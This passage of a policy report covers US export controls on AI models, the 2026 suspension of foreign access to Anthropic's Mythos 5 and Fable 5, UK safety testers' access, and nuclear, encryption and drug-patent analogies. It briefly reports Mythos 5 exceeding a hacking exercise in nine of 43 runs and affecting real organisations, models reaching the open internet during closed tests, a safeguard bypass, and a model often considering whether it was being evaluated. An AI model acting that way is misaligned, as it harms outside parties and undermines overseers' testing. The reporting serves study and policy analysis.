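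Critics argue that controls make other countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Winter-Levy reports a concern that the United Arab Emirates and India could abandon international safety projects if the United States cut off their access to chips and models. The policy researcher Zilan Qian argues that Americans damage safety work with China by presenting export controls as a form of AI safety. In a reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, siliconranch accepts that controls hamper cooperation somewhat but argues that the two can coexist, partly because different organisations usually handle them.

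Recent events support the reply. In September 2026, while American chip controls were still in force, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. DeepSeek published its risk policy less than three months later. The controls have not ended all exchange, though there might have been more without them.

Cybersecurity offers better evidence that export controls discourage legitimate research. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of certain tools and knowledge for breaking into computers. They wanted to restrict the sale of spyware, but the wording worried researchers who find and report security flaws. In 2015 HP stopped sponsoring a Tokyo hacking contest meant to get such flaws fixed, because it found the export rules too complicated. The members added exemptions in 2017 for reporting security flaws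 and responding to attacks.

AI safety researchers do similar work when they send a developer a new jailbreak, and they could face similar legal costs if a government controlled such knowledge. The rules might also catch people unawares, because some researchers, according to SIPRI, do not realise they are exporters. SIPRI adds that governments can rarely see transfers of software and knowledge without a special investigation. A vague entry on AI could therefore discourage careful laboratories without changing what careless ones do. Governments could avoid much of this harm by exempting safety testing and the reporting of flaws from the start, instead of adding the exemptions four years later.

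## When foreign safety testers lose access to a model

Until June 2026, American export rules generally did not restrict foreign testers who used a model over the internet without receiving a copy. Then the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing two of the company's models. The ban lasted 18 days. British testers again had trouble getting access to new American models that September.

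### Why public methods are not enough

Model access means being able to use a model without having a copy of it. Ordinary customers have shallow access, because the company's safeguards filter both their requests and the model's answers. Testers may get deeper access through an unreleased version or one with the safeguards switched off, and they may also be able to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

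Testers need this access even if every testing method is public, because a test result describes one particular model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it released more of its testing software on 18 June, six days into the ban. A developer in São Paulo could download the software but could not run it on either of the banned models.

Results from older models are a poor substitute for testing a new one because they can't show which abilities it has gained. In April 2026 the institute reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

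What testers can learn also depends on how deep their access is. Testing a model with its safeguards on shows how well they work, while testing it with them off shows what it could do for someone who got round them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that outside testers will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, but adds that nobody has agreed how much is enough. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

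### The order of 12 June

Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a similar model with stronger safeguards, for the general public.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend any foreign national's access to both models, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found it.

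The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The company objected that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear technical grounds.

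On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. All the partners were American organisations. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5.

The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to a headline on the technology news site IT Pro. The order may therefore have improved safety, although a request to fix the weakness might have done the same.

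### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one this broadly.

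According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter gave two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations allow the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

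Both grounds have weaknesses. The letter treated the models as "technology" but didn't name any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. Even the abandoned 2025 rule covered a model's weights, not the model itself. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

The June order also depended on treating remote use of the model as an export, on the grounds that access was a "release" of controlled technology. The department's export bureau had advised in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use generally is not an export. On this view, a tester in London who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

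A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown points out that this suggests the bureau doesn't already have that power.

The government could argue more narrowly that if a model writes working attack code on request, the answer itself may be controlled technology, even though the model never leaves the server. That could justify controlling certain answers or customers, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a Canadian from asking Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

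Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's legal powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No court therefore ruled on the order, and the next company to receive such an order will have no judgment to rely on.

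### Safety and defensive work during the ban

The June order restricted Anthropic's own staff more than the deemed-export rule, which normally lets a foreign employee run a finished program. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could not use Fable 5, even to test a fix for the weakness that worried the government. After the second letter, the same engineer could use Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, but apparently still not Fable 5.

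The UK institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model launched, alongside the US government and private testers. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allied governments, and Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those that lost access. The practical damage is hard to measure. The institute had already done its pre-launch work, and the 18-day gap might only have delayed further tests.

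The European Union waited longer for access. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended that offer within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until 10 September. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed the arrangement. The ban accounts for less than three weeks of the delay, so the rest must have had other causes, perhaps including further talks with the American government.

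Security specialists complained almost at once. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* reported more than 50 signatories, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) later reported nearly 150. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stamos also feared that American companies would stop building models that could do defensive research, since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user means to repair it or exploit it.

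According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter's signatories argued that the ban achieved little because other American models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do what had alarmed the government. But Stamos distinguished between the two banned models, saying that Fable 5 could help show that a flaw was real, whereas Mythos 5 could turn such findings into a fully automated attack. The signatories' argument is therefore strong for Fable 5 but weaker for Mythos 5.

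### New models withheld from British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had not given the model to the UK institute beforehand, though comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider shift towards protectionism.

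The British government played down the dispute. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which made the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 look like one company's decision.

Later that month it looked more like American policy. On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

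An American official told *Politico* that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, either American testers had finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British received it, or the policy had exceptions. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the government to add foreign partners. This suggests that officials were involved but does not prove that the White House made the decision.

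On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House.

By December the institute had published results for a newer model, Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) attributes its findings to pre-deployment testing. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that one experiment used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In another test, the institute found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Researchers would normally discover this by reading the model's reasoning. The institute therefore had much deeper access than a customer, although American officials may still have tested the model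 first.

| Model | What the UK institute had in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos preview | Access for a test of hacking ability, published in April |
| Fable 5 | A role in testing the safeguards before launch |
| Mythos 5 | A version with its hacking safeguards off, in tests reported in August |
| GPT-6 Astra | Access before public release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Reportedly no access before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Reportedly no access until the US government had tested them |
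| Mythos 5.2 | A pre-release version with its safeguards off |

AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but companies volunteered those systems. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The EU already has legal powers to demand access to general-purpose models, but those powers would not cancel an American ban, and a company subject to both might withdraw the model from Europe.

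### The security case and the nationality test

The American government had good reason to worry about these models. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) cites figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack on a company's network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half the steps, at about £65 an attempt. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis of the June order but accepts that public evidence supports the fear that foreign military intelligence could use the models.

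If officials believe that a safeguard has failed, they may need to act before they can write a general rule, which could take months. If a new model can find flaws in American power stations or banks, it makes sense to repair those flaws before giving the model to anyone else. Each additional laboratory with an unprotected version, even one in a country with a friendly government, increases the risk that something will go wrong.

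The UK institute, AISI, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its testing.

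These are reasons to control who gets an unprotected model and how they run it, but nationality is a poor basis for deciding either. The June order shut out British officials who had tested Fable 5's safeguards, but it was meant to leave access open to any American, including those who wanted to commit crimes such as breaking into a bank. Accidents also happen in American laboratories. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed.

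The test was also hard to apply. Most online services never ask for a passport, and a spy could use an American's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality. It was even unclear whom the test covered. Anthropic wrote of "foreign nationals", but Mayer Brown wrote of "foreign persons", which in export law excludes permanent residents of the United States.

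Within two weeks, the government moved away from deciding access by personal nationality. Under the second letter, a Brazilian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but a British government tester still could not. Checking an organisation is far easier than checking millions of individuals, and the government could have approved the UK institute as it did the power company.

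The September request served the stated aim better because it was for a delay rather than a ban. But if the delay runs past the launch, the British institute can't test the model before release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says the institute has more capacity than its American counterpart, so American users could lose useful warnings too. A short, fixed period for the American review would protect the head start and still leave the British time to test.

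Mayer Brown suggests that the export bureau could publish a control with technical thresholds for the most dangerous abilities, so that developers would know in advance which models it covered. The Surrey researchers want Britain to negotiate guaranteed access directly with other governments, because a contract with Anthropic is of little use when the US government orders the company to switch the model off.

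## Whether sharing a safety method strengthens a rival

American officials restricted access to Mythos 5 because a hostile government might use it to attack computer networks. The case for keeping a safety method from a rival is less obvious, since an accident with a Chinese model could hurt Americans too. The usual reason for withholding one is that a method for making AI systems more reliable can also make them more useful, including to an army.

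### The argument for withholding

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research organisation, gives a clear version of this argument. Spelled out in full, the argument makes four claims about a safety method:

- It makes AI systems more capable or easier to deploy.
- The rival does not have it and would not soon get it anyway.
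- The rival would use it to move ahead or to take more risks.
- The harm from this would outweigh the benefit of fewer accidents.

If any of these claims is false, a government has little to gain from withholding the method.

RAND gives several examples of how safety methods could also improve capability. Developers could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train that ability. Interpretability research has occasionally inspired more efficient model designs, which would help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. But other safety methods may have no such effect.

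A rival may also already have the method or be about to discover it. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually find most of what American researchers find, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the model, if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

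In Gan's example, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. That figure rests on the scenario's assumptions and does not measure China's actual dependence on American research. It also covers all kinds of knowledge, but a government could share a safety method while keeping its best techniques for building powerful models secret.

Even a rival that lacks the method might use it only to prevent accidents. RAND worries that such "seatbelts and brakes" would let Chinese organisations move faster, for example by putting an AI system that is safer but still unreliable into a military role. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about cars, claiming that drivers with better safety equipment took enough extra risks to cancel its benefit. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws had saved lives, with no significant sign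 of more reckless driving. A government racing for military advantage may behave differently from a commuter, but their finding shows that safety equipment doesn't always cause enough extra risk to cancel its benefit.

Some evidence suggests that rivals also take risks for other reasons. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified development race, and their unsafe choices depended on their position and on what their opponent did. If governments behave similarly, one that is falling behind may take risks whether or not anyone shares safety methods with it. However, the races were short, and these patterns come from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered.

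Suppose that sharing does sometimes speed up a rival. It could still be worthwhile if it prevents enough accidents. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a closely related choice. A laboratory discovers that its model has a dangerous ability and can warn the public. The warning lets other people take precautions, such as repairing vulnerable software, but it also hints that the laboratory has made progress, which may lead a competitor to speed up. In simplified form:

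change in accident risk = (chance that the competitor speeds up × extra risk if it does) − risk removed by the precautions

For example, suppose the precautions remove 4 percentage points of risk, and the competitor has a 50% chance of speeding up, which would add 6 points. On average, the warning then adds 3 points and removes 4, so accident risk falls by 1 point.

Ding proves that if a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings always reduce that risk. A warning costs money to prepare and may shrink the laboratory's lead, so the laboratory will issue one only if the precautions it prompts do more good than the competitor's reaction does harm. Warnings may not reduce the risk if someone pays the laboratory to publish them. Laboratories that are further ahead have more to lose, so they warn less often.

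A government deciding whether to share a safety method faces a similar calculation, except that the rival itself would take the precautions. Nobody has measured the quantities involved. RAND lists ways sharing could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely they are or how many accidents sharing would prevent.

### Capability spillovers in three methods

A safety method can have a capability spillover, the side effect that gave companies a commercial reason to adopt human-feedback training. The method may improve the model's work or make people more willing to deploy the model. Some methods do only one of these.

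Human-feedback training is a safety technique that also improves performance, as Bucknall and colleagues note. In OpenAI's 2022 work, the performance gain was mostly in usefulness, and the training slightly lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation. But Chinese companies have used the method since at least 2023, so withholding it now would achieve almost nothing.

A misuse classifier, such as Anthropic's weapons classifier, can make a chatbot easier to deploy, even though it does not make the chatbot better at anything. For example, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards than the restricted Mythos 5. A Chinese company with such a classifier might release a powerful model that it would otherwise have kept private. This would do little harm if the classifier worked well, but if it worked badly, many more people could use a dangerous model.

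A government could also use the classifier for censorship. The list of forbidden topics is in ordinary language, so an engineer could replace nerve agents with political dissent and retrain the classifier. This is a serious objection to helping a government that has no censorship system, but a weaker one for China, because Chinese chatbots already filter political content.

Verifying computing use means confirming how much computing power a developer has used, for instance to check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. In the agreement that Gan examines, the United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. Bucknall and colleagues judge that methods for confirming how much computing power a training run used probably do not advance AI capabilities. A rival can't work out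 how to train a better model just from knowing that one took 10^26 operations. The main danger is that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security.

In Gan's model, such checks could help two countries sustain a pause in developing more powerful AI models when each fears that the other will continue in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would need less time to succeed, and the other country would have less time to respond. In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. They can sustain it for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but not at all if it costs twice as much. If both also do a matching, verified amount of safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months at the original monitoring cost.

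These figures are illustrative and cover only the resources that monitoring uses. Gan leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre, which may worry governments most.

### Four areas of cooperation compared

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals could work together on AI safety. They rate each area for the risk that cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

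| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

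Protocols are agreed procedures, such as safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. They get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Verification also gets low risk ratings, because it confirms claims about a system and usually does not require anyone to improve it. A dishonest partner could plant a hidden flaw in a jointly designed checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues think that publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce this danger.

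Infrastructure includes shared software and computing clusters, which people can use for many purposes besides safety. Evaluations test what a model can do, and testers often need techniques for getting its best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can also reveal what the testers know.

RAND similarly favours cooperation on protocols. It notes that all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, so the United States might learn from China's experience. But RAND thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation, which would rule out much of the verification research that Bucknall and colleagues consider promising.

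The ratings are expert judgements. No study has tracked how much capability leaked from past joint projects in each area. Bucknall and colleagues also do not weigh the benefits of cooperation. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, so the ratings may miss risks that would worry a Chinese official more.

The four areas are also broad. Testing chatbots for false statements falls under evaluations, but two countries could do it together without revealing much. A joint design for a monitoring device inside AI chips might reveal a lot, even though it falls under verification. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar exception for tests of monitoring systems, which would include misuse classifiers. They think cooperating on these tests seems less risky than jointly testing the models themselves.

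### Permissive action links

The United States faced a similar choice over the safety of nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, so a thief or rogue officer who seized one could not easily set it off.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, also discussed the locks in a public speech in December 1962. The United States stood to gain from Soviet locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed an American city. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The economist Thomas Schelling later said that a 12-year-old who had the concept could understand the mechanics within minutes. The Soviet Union did develop its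 own locks, but it is hard to know how much American help contributed.

The United States was less generous to China. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and returned with a request for help with these locks. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a weak reason, because the treaty bans helping new countries build nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew considered the refusal very short-sighted.

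By 1994, American scientists thought Russia might have helped China with the locks. If so, the refusal delayed a safety improvement and gave Russia the chance to provide it.

Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, was a harder case. RAND reports that American policymakers feared the locks would make Pakistan more confident about keeping its weapons ready for use, which could increase the overall danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a more serious obstacle, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. In 2007 the *New York Times* reported that legal restrictions had stopped the United States from sharing the technology, and that Pakistani officials suspected any American device might contain a secret "kill switch". The United States instead provided help, including training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites.

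Pakistan's suspicion shows that a recipient may refuse a safety method even when its owner is willing to share it. A Chinese developer would have similar reasons to distrust a ready-made American classifier whose weights it could not fully understand. It would be safer for the developer to build its own from a published description.

American engineers built later versions of the locks more deeply into the weapons, so explaining the locks risked exposing the weapons' design. AI safeguards may be changing in the same way. Anthropic's newer weapons classifier reads the chatbot's internal activity, so helping a rival install it could require one side to reveal details of its most advanced model.

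### Laboratory exchanges with Russia and China

The United States shared much more with Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. American officials feared that someone would steal or sell Russian nuclear material, and in 1992 weapons scientists from the two countries began working together to secure it. An agreement that lasted from 1994 to 2005 extended this work to the safety and security of warheads. The scientists had known each other for years, which helped them protect secrets. An American could warn a Russian colleague that a design would fail and still keep the American alternative secret.

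They also worked on how to inspect a warhead without exposing its design, a problem similar to one that inspectors of AI data centres would face. Radiation from a warhead can show whether it contains weapons-grade plutonium, but a detailed reading also reveals secrets about the material. In 2000, scientists demonstrated an "information barrier" at Los Alamos. It took the reading inside a shielded system and displayed only a yes or no answer to a question agreed in advance. Neither government ever used it to check compliance with a treaty. A device could apply the same principle to AI by reporting only whether a training run had stayed below a limit.

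The exchanges with China were smaller and more one-sided. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had conducted about 45. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, concluded that China would have more to learn from cooperation than Russia did. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, unaware that it was carrying out a nuclear test that week.

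The Chinese scientists wanted broad cooperation in basic science and were also interested in weapons safety. American agencies, worried about espionage, limited the programme mainly to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material. Its most important result was a model storage site in Beijing, which the two sides showed to Chinese officials in June 1998. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and a barcode system, and the Chinese supplied the building, the fencing and equipment for measuring nuclear material.

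Chinese institutes worried about leaks too. One declined a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests from ground vibrations because it feared the results would help Americans estimate the size of past Chinese explosions. Verification research was sensitive here even though it was meant to support a treaty that both countries had signed.

The exchanges stopped in 1999 after an investigation by a US House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox. The record is more complicated than supporters of cooperation sometimes suggest when they call the Cox Report a false alarm. The committee first investigated whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It extended the investigation to the nuclear laboratories in October 1998 because an informant had given American intelligence evidence in 1995 that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced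 American warhead.

An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. The panel thought Chinese scientists were more likely to have used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American warheads. But it urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they could improve nuclear safety. A group of Stanford scholars found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report.

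The joint projects could not have been the source of the leak, because they began in 1997 and the informant's evidence surfaced in 1995. But scientists from the two countries had been visiting each other since the 1970s, so the dates do not rule out a leak during an earlier visit. Hecker, who helped create the programme and has a personal stake in defending it, reports that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

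The damage lasted much longer than the programme. China broke off contact with the American laboratories for several years. When American officials tried to restart the exchanges in 2003, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could get the administration to agree only that it had been legal. The general would not compromise, partly because the Cox Report had led many Chinese people to believe that their scientists' achievements were stolen.

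Some civilian work resumed, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme with Chinese experts that ran from 2014 to 2020. But NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, leaving experts to continue the discussion.

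Hecker believes the cooperation greatly improved security at China's civilian nuclear sites, but does not know how much the military sites benefited. American scientists could no longer find out after they lost direct contact with the weapons laboratory in 1999.

### The open contest for an encryption standard

The United States took almost the opposite approach when it replaced its main encryption standard. IBM had designed the old one in the 1970s, and many people feared it contained a deliberate weakness because the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, had influenced the design and the reasons for some choices were secret. Researchers later learned that one of the features people distrusted because of this secrecy in fact protected the cipher against an attack that was not yet publicly known.

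In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to propose a replacement. Entrants had to publish their designs and let anyone use the winning one without paying royalties. NIST received 15 suitable entries, and specialists spent about two years trying to break them. At the first conference, in 1998, cryptographers found a weakness in the German entry, Magenta, soon after its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and the following year it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

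Publication made AES easier to trust because anyone could look for a hidden weakness. In 2003 the American government approved it for protecting even top-secret information. By contrast, NIST withdrew its support for a random-number generator in 2014, after reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. Rivals designing a tool to verify each other's computing use would have good reason to publish the design, as was done with AES.

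AES also made strong encryption freely available to foreign governments and criminals whose messages American spies wanted to read. But other strong ciphers were already public, so keeping AES secret would have done little to stop them from encrypting their messages. American banks, companies and government offices gained a great deal from having a cipher they could trust. China and Russia still developed their own encryption standards.

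AI safeguards can only partly follow the example of encryption. The AES cipher stays secure even when an attacker knows its entire design, because its security depends on a secret key that nobody can realistically guess. Developers could similarly publish the design of a weapons classifier while keeping its threshold and its most dangerous training data private. But an attacker can learn a good deal about the threshold by trying different questions.

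## Compulsory licences and the disputes over HIV and cancer medicines

Drug companies have rarely let everyone use their patents for free, the way the designers of AES did with their cipher. For about thirty years, governments have argued over when a country may use a patented medicine without the owner's consent. The arguments began with HIV drugs and later spread to cancer drugs. They show what governments can do to get a patented invention across borders when its owner objects.

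### What TRIPS changed

A generic is one company's copy of another company's medicine, usually sold at a much lower price. Before TRIPS, each country decided for itself whether to allow generics of new drugs. In the mid-twentieth century, half the members of the Paris Convention granted no patents on medicines, farm technologies or both (Baker, 2025, *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation*). From the early 1970s India patented ways of making medicines but not the medicines themselves, so Indian companies could legally copy a new drug if they found another way to make it. Countries without drug factories could import the copies.

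TRIPS took away most of this freedom. Article 27 of the WTO agreement requires members to offer patents in every field, including medicines, for products and processes that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. Members may not treat one field worse than another or favour goods made at home over imports. Under Article 28, the owner of a product patent can stop others from making, using, selling or importing the product, and Article 33 makes the usual 20-year term a minimum.

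Developing countries had until 2000 to comply, and those that did not yet grant product patents on medicines had until 2005 to introduce them. India waited until 2005, so most of the early HIV drugs had no product patents there.

### What Article 31 allows

Suppose a government wants to issue a compulsory licence so that a local company can make a patented HIV drug without the owner's consent. Under Article 31:

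- The government must consider the request on its own merits, so it can't license every HIV drug at once.
- The company must first have asked the owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and failed to get one within a reasonable time.
- The licence must be limited to its purpose, and the government must be able to end it when the reason for it has gone.
- The owner can go on selling the drug and licensing others.
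- The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", taking into account the economic value of the licence.
- The owner can ask a court or another independent authority to review both the licence and the payment.
- The company must make the drug mainly for the home market.

Article 31 does not limit the reasons for licensing a drug. A government can act because the drug is too expensive, because it is in short supply or because the owner refuses to make it locally. The article restricts the reasons only for semiconductor technology, which governments may license only for public non-commercial use or to correct anticompetitive conduct.

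A government can skip the negotiations in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use. The last, known as government use, typically means that a health ministry orders generics for public hospitals. The government must still notify and pay the patent owner. Baker notes that the United States, long the leading critic of compulsory licences abroad, made the widest use of this power during the Covid-19 pandemic.

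TRIPS doesn't specify how much payment is adequate. *Summary Report on "Compulsory Licensing"* (Flythström and Jha, 2025) describes a survey by AIPPI, an international association of patent practitioners, which received 38 responses, mostly from national groups. The groups all agreed that the patent owner should always be paid, and wanted the amount decided case by case. Article 31 doesn't require the owner to share trade secrets or other know-how with the company receiving the licence, and most groups thought the owner should not have to.

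The least-developed countries, a United Nations category for more than 40 of the poorest, don't yet have to grant patents. WTO members agreed in 2021 to extend this general exemption until 1 July 2034, according to the UN (2021). A separate exemption for medicines runs until 1 January 2033. IP-Watch's *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (2015) reports that the medicines exemption followed two weeks of talks with the United States, and that the least-developed countries had asked for one with no end date.

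A country loses both exemptions when it leaves the category. Bangladesh, which has a large generic drug industry, was due to leave in November 2026. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly has postponed this to 24 November 2029 and also given Nepal three more years.

### Why the home-market rule failed countries without factories

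A compulsory licence does not help a country where nobody can make the drug, because the country still has to import it. The exemption for the poorest countries does not help either if the drug is patented where the factory is. Rwanda could ignore HIV patents, but Canadian patents could still prevent companies in Canada from supplying it.

The Canadian government could license a local company to make the drug, but under Article 31(f) the company would have to supply "predominantly" the Canadian market. TRIPS doesn't define the word. If it means more than half, a company that made 100 million tablets could export up to 49 million, but only if Canadians needed the other 51 million. In a country with few HIV patients, a licence meant mainly for export would break the rule. The only exception is for licences that correct anticompetitive conduct.

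Igbokwe and Tosato (2023), in *Access to Medicines and Pharmaceutical Patents*, explain that TRIPS closed off two sources of cheap medicine at about the same time, as HIV was spreading rapidly in Africa. Fewer countries left medicines unpatented, and countries that issued compulsory licences could no longer export most of the medicine made under them.

### South Africa's medicines law

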